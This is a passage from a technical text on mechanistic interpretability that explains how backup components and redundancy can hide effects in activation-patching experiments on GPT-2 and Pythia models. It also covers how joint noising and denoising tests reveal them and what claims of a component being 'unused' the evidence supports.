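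The varying doses might also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, since each ablation would disturb the signal by a different amount. Nobody can check this directly on ordinary text, because the dose formula requires a matched partner for every prompt.

Apart from the IOI test, the evidence for the linear law comes from a single task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits. Zero ablation often falls in this region, as it does for every pair in the table.

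### When compensation can erase an effect

Compensation usually shrinks an effect without removing it. A component that subtracts a fixed share of a signal leaves the rest. McGrath and colleagues found that from about layer 14 onwards, the compensation was on average smaller than the direct effect. If the iterative inference hypothesis is right, each later layer corrects only part of the remaining error. For example, if three successive layers each corrected half of the remaining error, a loss of 2 logits would shrink to 0.25.

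Partial compensation can be enough to produce a null result. If later components compensate for 70% of an effect, an effect of 0.5 shrinks to 0.15, which may fall below the threshold of a circuit search. If the spread across prompts stays the same, the experimenter also needs about eleven times as many prompt pairs to detect the smaller effect.

Full compensation occurs too. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it on IOI sentences in Pythia models of six sizes. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name, adjusting the number of heads so that each model lost a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits. Then they divided the response into three parts:

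$$\text{fall in margin} = \text{contribution removed} - \text{suppression released} - \text{backup response} - \text{normalization}$$

The ablation was repeated with some of the responding heads held at their clean values, to measure how much the responses mattered. The table gives the fall in the logit difference for four of the models.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall with normal responses | Fall with backup heads held fixed | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held fixed |
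|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In Pythia-410M, removing 0.80 logits of support for the right name slightly *increased* the margin. An experimenter with only that result might conclude that the heads are useless or mildly harmful. With the responses blocked, the margin fell by 0.73. (In the larger models, the fall exceeds the contribution removed, because blocking some heads also affects the heads after them.)

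Compensation in the smallest model depended on the suppressing heads. On clean runs they subtracted about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the margin, so they could offset a large loss by subtracting less. In the 12-billion-parameter model they subtracted only 0.2 logits, and about two-thirds of the damage reached the output.

Ablating the ten most important retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL also produced both kinds of response. The network restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from other components, and 0.14 from normalization. The normalization share was small even though these were zero ablations, which supports the view that normalization matters less for logit differences.

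Other components can compensate even when a component is degraded rather than removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

These are averages over templated sentences, and Rushing and Nanda also expect complete repair to be most likely on a narrow set of prompts. An average near zero can result from too little repair on some prompts and too much on others.

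An experimenter can often detect compensation by comparing a head's direct effect with its patching effect. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the patching effect is zero, something downstream has changed. Heads in the last layers have little downstream of them that could change. For example, a head in layer 11 of GPT-2 small has only one MLP layer and the final normalization after it, so backup heads can't explain its null result.

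Comparing a component's direct effect with its patching effect doesn't work for components that act mainly through other heads. L0H1 writes its signal at the second "John", not at the last token, so it has no direct effect on the prediction. If a similar head had a patching effect of zero, both effects would be zero whether the head did nothing or an induction head was sending the same signal. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to change the other heads as well.

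## Testing for redundancy with reverse and joint patches

To tell a redundant component from an unused one, an experimenter has to remove the contributions of other components that could compensate for it. She can restore the component's clean activation in an otherwise corrupted run, or patch corrupted activations into several components at once in a clean run.

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two directions of patching using logic gates. Components A and B both feed a third component, which produces the behaviour. An OR gate needs only one clean input, while an AND gate needs both. The score is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives the patching effects for both gates, and for a circuit in which the behaviour depends only on B and A is unused.

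| Circuit | Noise A | Noise B | Denoise A | Denoise B | Noise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A unused | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising A has no effect in the OR gate, because B is still clean. Denoising A puts one clean input into a corrupted run, which is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1. Noising both inputs lowers the score to 0. (Heimersheim and Nanda's paragraph on the OR gate has "denoising" in two places where the argument requires "noising".)

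Noising A has an effect of 0 both in the OR gate and when A is unused. Denoising A distinguishes these two cases but does not distinguish the AND gate from an unused A, so the experimenter needs both results. Noising both inputs together has an effect of 1 in every row, so this result is informative only when compared with the sum of the separate noising effects, which is 0 in the OR gate, 2 in the AND gate and 1 when A is unused.

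The same two heads can form either gate, depending on how a later unit uses their outputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy model in which two heads each output 1 and the later unit reads their sum, $x$. If the unit computes $\max(0, x - 1)$, it needs both heads, which makes an AND gate. If it computes $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, either head alone brings the output to its maximum of 1, which makes an OR gate. If it passes on the sum, each head has a separate effect, and Chen and colleagues call this an ADDER gate.

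They also looked for gates in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by searching for important connections twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They counted connections found only by noising as AND gates, those found only by denoising as OR gates, and those found by both as ADDER gates. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and used KL divergence to measure how much that component still affected the output.

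| Gate | Both connections kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.00 |

This illustrates the three patterns more than it tests them. The last column has to be zero because the receiving component then has no clean input left. A connection also entered the OR group only if noising it had little effect. Still, the OR row comes closer to showing overdetermination than the evidence Mueller had in 2024, because cutting one connection doesn't change what the other sender receives, so the other sender can't have switched on in response.

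### Splitting the noising effect

Vaidvanathan and colleagues turn the comparison between the two directions into a measurement. It takes four runs: the clean run, the corrupted run, the noised run and the denoised run. The interaction between component $M$ and the rest of the model is

$$\text{interaction} = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, M \leftarrow \text{corrupted}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, M \leftarrow \text{clean}) + Y(\text{corrupted})$$

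The first two terms are the noising effect, and the last two are the denoising effect with its sign reversed. Therefore

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction is how much a component's effect changes when the rest of the model goes from corrupted to clean. In the OR gate, A's effect falls from 1 to 0, so the interaction is −1. In the AND gate, it rises from 0 to 1, so the interaction is +1. If contributions are additive, the interaction is 0.

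For the name mover L9H9, the denoising effect is 2.575 logits and the interaction is −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of

$$2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294$$

Here are the same quantities for L9H9 and four other heads in the IOI circuit, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
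| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H6 has the second-largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but it ranks 142nd for noising because noising it improves the margin. A search that kept the heads with the largest positive noising effects would therefore discard L9H6, one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output. L9H9 falls from rank 1 for denoising to rank 12 for noising. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers fall from ranks between 4 and 12 to ranks between 15 and 128.

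Ranking by denoising instead causes the opposite problem. All nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads are in the top 26 by noising effect, but only L5H5, at rank 19, is in the top 26 by denoising effect. These heads contribute almost entirely through interaction, because their signal is useful only if other heads act on it. Since the two directions miss different heads in the same circuit, picking the better direction for a given task doesn't solve the problem.

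The sign of the interaction doesn't identify a gate by itself. L10H7 has a positive interaction, as a component in an AND gate would, but it lowers the right answer's score in both settings, though by less in the clean run.

### When the interaction vanishes

The interaction is zero if the component has the same value on both prompts, or if everything that runs alongside the component does. It is also zero if the later layers simply add the component's contribution to the rest, without a cap or threshold that depends on both. In other cases, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a limit on its size:

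$$|\text{interaction}| \le \lVert \Delta_M \rVert \times \lVert \Delta_B \rVert \times \text{maximum curvature}$$

Here $\Delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\Delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, meaning the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. The curvature is how fast the slope of the score changes over the region between the four runs. If a more closely matched prompt pair halves both changes and the curvature stays the same, the limit falls to a quarter of its previous value.

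This explains why the two directions of patching agree on some tasks and hardly at all on others. For subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural, the noising and denoising effects of GPT-2 small's heads have a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation is 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on the year task. It can be lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for IOI with three unrelated names and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for the year task.

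A small interaction doesn't rule out redundancy. Suppose A and B form an OR gate, but the corrupted prompt changes only A's signal. B keeps the score at 1 on both prompts, so noising A and denoising A both have an effect of 0, and the interaction is also 0. The experimenter can detect this particular case by checking whether the clean and corrupted scores differ. Here they are equal, so she would need a corrupted prompt that changes both signals.

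### Noising two components together

The most direct test for redundancy is to noise two components at once and compare the result with their separate effects. Write $Y(A)$ for the score with A noised, $Y(A,B)$ for the score with both noised, and $Y(\emptyset)$ for the clean score. Then

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(A,B) = \text{effect of } A + \text{effect of } B + I(A,B)$$

$$I(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A,B) - Y(\emptyset)$$

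The pair interaction $I(A,B)$ is the amount by which A's noising effect grows when B is already noised, which equals the amount by which B's noising effect grows when A is already noised.

For the OR gate, $I(A,B) = 1 + 1 - 0 - 1 = +1$. For the AND gate, it is $0 + 0 - 0 - 1 = -1$. These signs are the reverse of those given by the previous formula, where the OR gate had an interaction of −1. The previous formula measures how a component's effect changes when the rest of the model goes from corrupted to clean, while the pair interaction measures how it changes when the partner goes from clean to corrupted. In a network with only two components, one quantity is therefore the negative of the other. An experimenter who confuses the two conventions will mistake redundancy for dependence.

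Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a real example from the year task in GPT-2 small. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 logits, and ablating MLP layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

An earlier study of the task described the first few MLP layers mostly as a chain, in which each relies on the ones before it. A chain should produce negative pair interactions, because ablating an early layer already removes some of what a later one would have used. Layer 0 does have negative interactions with layers 1, 2 and 3, between −0.286 and −0.391, but layer 2's positive interactions with layers 1 and 3 don't fit a pure chain.

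The IOI circuit has the same kind of chain. Noising L8H6 removes 1.214 logits and noising L5H5 removes 1.082, but noising both removes about 1.79, which is 0.50 less than the sum. L5H5 sends its signal through S-inhibition heads such as L8H6, so the sum counts part of the damage twice. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, previous token or induction head have negative interactions.

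With more than two components, the formula adds an interaction term for every larger group as well:

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{effect of } M + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

If any one of three components is enough for the behaviour, noising one or two of them has no effect. The interaction term for each pair is zero, and the full effect of 1 from noising all three is in the three-way interaction term. A null result for every pair therefore doesn't rule out redundancy among three components.

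### Telling the mechanisms apart

Overdetermination, preemption and release of opposition can all hide the effect of removing a component A. Reverse and joint patches distinguish them, at least in the ideal case where compensation is complete. The table uses a clean score of 3 and a corrupted score of 0. "Partner" means the second sufficient cause, the backup or the opposing component. In the last row, where A is unused, it means a component that produces the whole score.

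| Mechanism | Noise A | Noise partner | Noise both | Denoise partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Release of opposition | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| A unused | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the preemption row, denoising the backup has no effect because the patch copies its value from the clean run, where the backup was idle. Noising it has no effect either. A fully dormant backup therefore looks unused in both directions, and only a test with A already noised reveals it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* shows formally that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant components.

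Release of opposition also produces a positive pair interaction. In the table, the separate effects sum to −3 and the joint effect is 0, so the interaction is +3, the same as for the two redundant mechanisms. The partner's negative effect distinguishes release of opposition from redundancy.

Noising the negative name mover L10H7 in the intact model improves the margin by 1.25 logits, but noising it after the three name movers have been noised lowers the margin by 0.27. The pair interaction between L10H7 and the group of name movers is therefore about +1.5. L10H7 normally works against the name movers, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the interaction alone that it is their backup.

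### Which backup heads respond

A large gap between the denoising and noising effects suggests redundancy but can have other causes. In the corrupted IOI prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie, the negative name movers have no "Mary" to attend to. If the experimenter denoises L9H9, these heads probably can't lower the logit for "Mary" as they would in a clean run. Some of L9H9's gap may therefore come from this missing suppression.

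Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the eight backup name movers by noising each one in the intact model and again with all three name movers noised. If a head takes over from the name movers, noising it should have a larger effect in the second case.

| Head | Denoising effect | Noising effect, name movers intact | Noising effect, name movers noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
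| L10H1 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L9H0 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L10H2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H9 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| L9H7 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

L10H2 behaves as expected of a backup, since its effect in the intact model is so small that many searches would discard it, but grows sixfold when the name movers are removed. L11H2 switches from harming the right answer to supporting it. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 hardly change, even though they have larger gaps between denoising and noising than L10H2.

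So an experimenter who relied on the gap would have picked the wrong heads. The gap is a reason to run a joint test, which is needed to determine whether the two components are redundant.

Wang and colleagues may still be right to call L9H0 a backup head despite these numbers. They measured each head's direct effect on the output after the knockout, while the table gives its total effect, which later components can reduce. They also replaced activations with averages, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues used values from individual corrupted prompts.

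### When noising more does less damage

Patching more components together doesn't always have a larger effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised three sets of heads in GPT-2 small on the same 1,000 IOI prompt pairs.

| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the IOI circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head does about 1.1 logits less damage than noising the circuit alone. The damage was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual sentences can't explain the difference. The interaction between the two sets is −2.52 because the other heads help the right answer by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised.

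Both results are easy to misread. The other 118 heads help in the intact model, although the difference between 4.75 and 3.68 seems to show that they are harmful. And an experimenter who noises a very large set to catch every backup could get a smaller effect than a well-chosen set would give. Suppose one set of heads adds 1 logit to the right answer, and a second set takes 1 logit away when the first is noised together with a third. Patching all three sets at once could hide the loss.

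It is therefore safer to enlarge the patched set in steps and report the effect after each step. If a candidate's effect changes sign along the way, "helpful" and "harmful" describe it only in a particular state of the network.

### Two meanings of "redundant"

Some papers use "redundant" for the opposite result. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, redundancy means that a joint ablation does less damage than the separate ablations added together. The paper reports redundancy in one model, AlphaMed-8B, where ablating a head and a set of neurons together did about 24% less damage than the sum, but it notes that this is a single measurement without replication.

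*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, follows the same convention. Ablating L22H10 and L22H11 separately gives KL divergences that add up to 0.019, while ablating both together gives 0.004. The paper labels the pair "strongly redundant" and describes a group containing both heads as mutually substitutable backups. But if each head could compensate for the loss of the other, ablating both should do more damage than the two separate ablations combined, as it does in an OR gate.

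When two components form a chain, their joint effect is below the sum of their separate effects, as with L5H5 and L8H6. With KL divergence, the joint effect can also fall below the sum because the two ablations move the output in opposite directions and partly cancel. KL divergence also grows with the square of a small change, so two equal changes in the same direction give a joint divergence of about twice the sum, even if the components are unrelated. The logit difference is a better score here.

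Terms for the opposite case vary too. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) ablates IOI heads by replacing them with their averages, and reports that L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 have little effect one at a time but contribute substantially in pairs, which it calls "synergy". A paper's label is therefore a poor guide to whether a null result for one component hides a backup, but comparing the separate effects with the joint effect is enough to tell.

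### Too many combinations

Testing every combination of heads is infeasible. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets in total. With 1,000 prompt pairs per combination, testing all the head pairs takes over 10 million patched runs, and testing all the triples takes nearly 500 million. Testing all the head pairs at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about 515 false positives if no pair interacted.

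Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even in such a large search, because networks may encode some kinds of phenomena redundantly more often than others. The missing components would then not be a random sample, and the resulting account of the network would be systematically biased.

Denoising can narrow the search with little compute, since a component with a large denoising effect and a small noising effect is a good candidate. If there are 20 such heads, only 190 pairs need testing. Mueller suggests that experimenters without matched prompts inject a high activation into a component when it is inactive, as well as ablating it when it is active. Neither denoising nor Mueller's method finds a dormant backup.

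To find those, the experimenter can noise the components she already knows and scan the rest again. With the three name movers noised, the second scan takes 141 patched runs per prompt pair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that the growth in a component's effect between the two scans is the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, so she doesn't have to measure each interaction separately.

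The result of a redundancy test depends on what the researcher removes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used a gradient-based method to search four models for circuits that represent whether something is alive. It then removed the circuit found in each model and repeated the search, which found almost nothing else that could do the task. The paper takes this as evidence against a strong, compact backup circuit, but not against redundancy spread over many more connections.

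Such a test could also miss a compact backup, because the backup may depend on parts of the circuit that the experimenter has removed. The backup name movers need a signal from the S-inhibition heads that indicates which name to avoid. If she noises all 26 heads of the IOI circuit, she removes the S-inhibition heads too, so the known backup name movers and any unknown ones lose that signal. Removing the three name movers and leaving their inputs alone is a better test.

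Joint patching requires some idea of which components do the same job. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit form 325 pairs, but only 48 of them fall within one of the circuit's seven functional groups. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in the circuit almost always combine inputs with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates tend to combine different functions, as when an induction head needs both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. Pairs within a group are therefore the natural place to look for redundancy, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that researchers can't assume such clear functional groups in other models and tasks.

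Without groups, a greedy search is a reasonable compromise, as Mueller suggests. The experimenter noises the head with the largest effect, keeps it noised, scans the remaining heads, and repeats. Ten rounds take 1,395 patched runs per prompt pair. The weakness is the choice of the first head. If heads A and B form a perfect OR gate, noising either one alone has no effect, so the search selects neither and misses their joint effect. Starting with the head that has the largest *denoising* effect avoids this.

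### Circuits that leave out the second copy

The same problem affects programs that search for circuits automatically. Chen and colleagues describe how ACDC, the program that deletes connections with small effects, handles an OR gate. It noises the connection from A, finds no change in the score, and permanently deletes that connection. It then noises the connection from B. Since A is now missing, the score drops sharply and ACDC keeps B. The final diagram shows only B, although the two connections are equally capable. If ACDC had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

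Gradient-based searches do worse on OR gates. They estimate each connection's effect with all the others still clean, so they score both A and B low and may omit both.

A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour can therefore still be incomplete. A circuit is faithful if it can do the task when everything outside it is corrupted, and one input to each OR gate is enough for that. It is complete if it contains all the important parts. Chen and colleagues test completeness by removing the circuit and checking that the rest of the model fails. To pass, the circuit must include every input to each OR gate, because any input left in the model keeps the gate working.

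*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that if two sets of connections with little overlap make matching contributions to the output, each can form a faithful circuit for the task. Finding a faithful circuit therefore doesn't show that the components outside it are unused. The proof assumes that the network is roughly linear locally and that such matching sets exist, so it doesn't show how common they are.

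Chen and colleagues propose running any search in both directions and keeping the connections with the largest combined effects. This at most doubles the computing time. They compared circuits of 500 connections on the IOI task. The table shows the model's accuracy after they removed each circuit, so lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
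|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (deletes one connection at a time) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| EAP (gradient estimates) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Edge Pruning (learns which connections to keep) | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The improvement is largest for the gradient method, which fits the argument that this method misses both inputs to an OR gate. The improvement is slight for ACDC. Denoising alone does nearly as well on this measure, but the circuits it finds reproduce the behaviour less accurately because they lack parts of the AND gates.

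The combined search also gives more consistent results. When Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI search with different random seeds, pairs of ACDC circuits differed in about 15 fewer connections on average than with noising alone, and pairs of Edge Pruning circuits differed in about 45 fewer. This suggests that some of the variation between circuits comes from choosing arbitrarily among interchangeable connections.

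The gate labels are less reliable than the combined search. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by keeping the same number of connections in both searches, but a hard threshold can still produce misleading labels. With a cut-off of 0.10, a connection with a noising effect of 0.09 and a denoising effect of 0.11 would count as part of an OR gate, though its two effects are almost equal. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that other kinds of gates may exist. One is XOR, which responds when exactly one of its inputs is active, and comparing the two circuits can't identify it.

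### Benchmarks without redundancy

Researchers often test search methods on small transformers whose circuits they already know. They write a short program and compile it into transformer weights with a tool called Tracr. A good method should recover exactly the components that the program uses.

Tracr models contain very little of what makes redundancy hard to detect. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patched component can therefore interact with the rest of the model only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts.

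Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interactions in all 129 compiled programs of the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and every prompt pair. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Noising and denoising give the same effect when there is no interaction, so a method that uses only one direction can get a perfect score on a program without interactions and still miss half of every OR gate in a language model.

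Mueller recommends building toy models that contain overdetermination and preemption. The two-head model that Chen and colleagues built is a very small example of overdetermination. With noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning each found one of the two heads in the model's OR gate, and the gradient method found neither.

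## When the evidence supports saying a component is unused

Two components can have the same null effect but warrant very different descriptions. In a hypothetical model that completes IOI sentences with a clean logit difference of 4, noising either attention head A or attention head B lowers the difference by 0.02 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.07. Both intervals lie inside the margin of 0.1 logits that the experimenter set in advance.

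She patched both heads exactly, at every token at once, on prompt pairs that change both heads' outputs a lot, and the logit difference had room to change. That rules out several measurement errors. The two heads give different results on the remaining checks.

| Check (all numbers invented) | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Noising alone | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Denoising alone | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Largest extra loss when she noises another head too | 1.18 | 0.04 |
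| Single tokens, other metrics, other prompt families | Not yet run | All inside their margins |
| Signal of 0.1 planted in the head | Detected | Detected |

### What she may claim about each head

Head A interacts with a third head, C. Noising C alone causes a loss of 0.10 logits, but noising A and C together causes a loss of 1.30. The separate effects add up to only 0.12, so the other 1.18 logits are lost only when both heads are noised.

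The experimenter may therefore say that A can support the right answer, that C largely makes up for its loss, and that the model did not need A on these prompts while C was intact. She can't call A unused. She also can't say that A contributes 1.18 logits, because that is the combined effect of A and C.

Noising C alone did not raise the score, so C is not an opposing head. Denoising C would help show whether it supports the answer alongside A or only after A is gone.

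She should check two other explanations for the 1.18. If she found C by trying all 143 possible partners, 1.18 is probably a little too high. But the standard error for each partner is 0.04, so the largest of 143 chance results would be only about 0.1. Measuring the pair again on new prompts would remove the bias. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) takes a similar precaution in GPT-2 small, selecting heads on one set of data and testing them on another. Five heads passed and had larger effects than random heads and heads from the same layer, but the evidence that their effects were specific to the task was not robust.

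The other possibility is that patching two heads simply disrupts the model. *What Would Falsify It?* controls for this by patching in values from two donors, one with a different cue from the clean run and one with the same cue. Any damage that both donors cause doesn't come from the change of cue. For Head A, the second donor could be another sentence about John and Mary with the same answer. If noising A and C from that sentence caused a drop of 0.1 logits, about 1.2 of the 1.30 would come from the change of names.

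The experimenter repeated the noising test on Head B after removing, one at a time, the ten heads with the largest noising effects and the ten with the largest denoising effects. The effect of noising B never exceeded the margin of 0.1 logits. She can say that she found no contribution from B above that margin to the choice of name, either with the other heads intact or with any one of those heads missing.

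B may still do something. Its output changes when the names change, so it receives some information about them, and the model may use that information for something other than choosing a name. B could also be a backup that matters only when two other heads are missing.

### Evidence that favours absence

The strongest evidence comes from the architecture. Suppose a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small writes something at the second "John". There is no later attention layer to move it to the last token, so it can't affect the prediction there, whatever the input and whatever the other heads do. This proof covers only the head's output at "John", because what the same head writes at the last token can still affect the prediction.

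Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a definition that makes the scope of such claims explicit. Let $\psi$ be everything the network does after a certain layer, and let $X$ be a set of activations at that layer. The behavioural null-space is the set of changes that make no difference anywhere in $X$:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X \,\}$$

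If the next layer's weights multiply a direction by zero and nothing else uses that direction, it is unused for every possible activation. A patching experiment can only check this for the activations and changes in its own data. An average effect of zero doesn't show that the direction is unused even within that data, since the individual effects may cancel.

An activation that stays constant over a broad range of text is also good evidence for a narrower claim, that the component carries no information about that text. Later layers may still rely on the constant, so removing the component could harm the model's performance. If the constant is zero, as for a neuron that never fires, removing the component changes nothing on the inputs tested.

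Classifiers can add to the evidence that a component is unused. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that if one classifier fails to read a fact from some activations, that is poor evidence that the fact is absent, because a better classifier might succeed. If every kind of classifier fails, he considers the evidence strong, though not conclusive. For Head B, such failures would make it less likely that the head passes on the fact in some way the patches missed.

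Saying a component is unused requires tight bounds on the effects of both removing and activating it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests 405 features in small Pythia models, each linked to a concept. Ablation counted as support for a feature if it harmed predictions of the concept's token more than predictions elsewhere. It supported 183 features and failed to support 222. Activating the features instead supported 100 of those 222. The activation test had no matched controls, so some of those 100 results may reflect effects that any disturbance would have.

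The same study shows how much a positive control can matter. For each feature, the researchers also ablated the direction in which the concept token's logit rises fastest. Ablating this direction should harm the model's prediction of that token.

| Model and layer | Control detected | Control had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
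| Pythia-410m, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |

In layer 8 of the larger model, ablating this direction usually harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions. A null result for a feature there is therefore almost no evidence that the feature is unused, even though the same procedure worked every time in layer 8 of the smaller model. A successful control in one model or layer does not validate a null result in another.

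### Wording that fits the evidence

*What Would Falsify It?* lists, for each kind of evidence, a control that could overturn it and the conclusion the evidence permits. The table does something similar for the four meanings of "unused". Each of the first four rows builds on the evidence in the rows above it.

| Evidence | Meaning of "unused" it supports | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| A noising effect near zero | None yet | "We detected no effect of noising X." |
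| An interval inside a margin set in advance, a changed activation, a sensitive metric and a positive control that worked | Not needed here, given everything else | "On these prompts, noising X alone changed the score by less than 0.1 on average." |
| A denoising effect inside the margin, and no extra effect after noising the likeliest substitutes | Not responsible for the difference between the prompts | "We found no contribution above 0.1 from X to this difference, alone or with Y or Z noised." |
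| The same results at other tokens, on other metrics and in other prompt families, with no outlying prompts | No effect on this behaviour, but only for the inputs tested | "We found no effect of X on this task in the four prompt families we tested." |
| A constant activation over a broad range of text | None by itself | "X carried no information about the text we tested." |
| No path from X to the output at that token | No effect on this behaviour on any input | "X at this token cannot affect this prediction." |
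| No path from X to any output, for example because its output weights are all zero | No effect on any behaviour | "The model does not use X." |

The evidence for Head A supports claims only up to the second row of the table, and the evidence for Head B supports claims up to the fourth. Only the last row permits an unqualified "does not use", and no amount of patching can provide the evidence that row requires.

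Stating the size of the effect also avoids a problem that Mueller describes. Patching gives a continuous effect, but researchers then apply a somewhat arbitrary threshold and report only which components are in the circuit. Readers can't tell whether an excluded component had no effect or one just below the threshold.

### Whether "this component is used" can be wrong

A sceptic could object that these standards make "this component is used" impossible to refute, because anyone can blame a null result on the prompts, the metric or a hidden backup component.

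But each of those explanations predicts a result that further experiments may not find. If the metric was saturated, the effect should appear on prompts where the model is less confident. If the experimenter patched the wrong token, patching the other tokens should reveal it. If a backup hid the effect, noising both components should reveal it. The prediction of a large joint effect would have been correct for head A, but for head B it would have failed with all twenty heads.

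A failed prediction counts against an explanation only if the test could have succeeded. *What Would Falsify It?* uses a check it calls a power gate. Before interpreting how concentrated an effect is in a few components, the researchers check on separate data that the effect is large compared with its spread and that the top components clearly beat random ones. Without this check, a circuit distributed across many components would look the same as a measurement too weak to find anything.

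Yetman answers a similar objection with the example of a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike. Nobody can replay that night, but an experimenter can rerun a model on the same input with one cause removed. He notes that if the house burns whichever cause one prevents, its burning was overdetermined. But the house would also burn both times if an arsonist had lit it and the other two causes did nothing. Ruling this out requires another run that prevents both the grease fire and the lightning.

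The claim that B has some effect on some input with some set of heads removed is too loose to refute, because there are too many sets of heads to test them all and a defender can always suggest an untested one. Anyone who argues that B is used should name the behaviour, the prompts and the heads that are hiding its effect. Yetman adds that overlapping causes are a problem for every science that learns by intervening, not only for work on neural networks.

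### Trying variants until something moves

The opposite mistake is to keep testing until an unused component appears to have an effect. Suppose we test Head B on 40 combinations of token, metric, partner and prompt family, and it has no real effect in any of them. At the usual 5% significance level, about two tests will still come out positive by chance.

The experimenter should therefore report how many variants she tried and correct for them. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the damage from ablating a direction with the damage from ablating $N = 500$ random directions in the same layer. If $n$ of the random ones do at least as much damage,

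$$p = \frac{n + 1}{N + 1}$$

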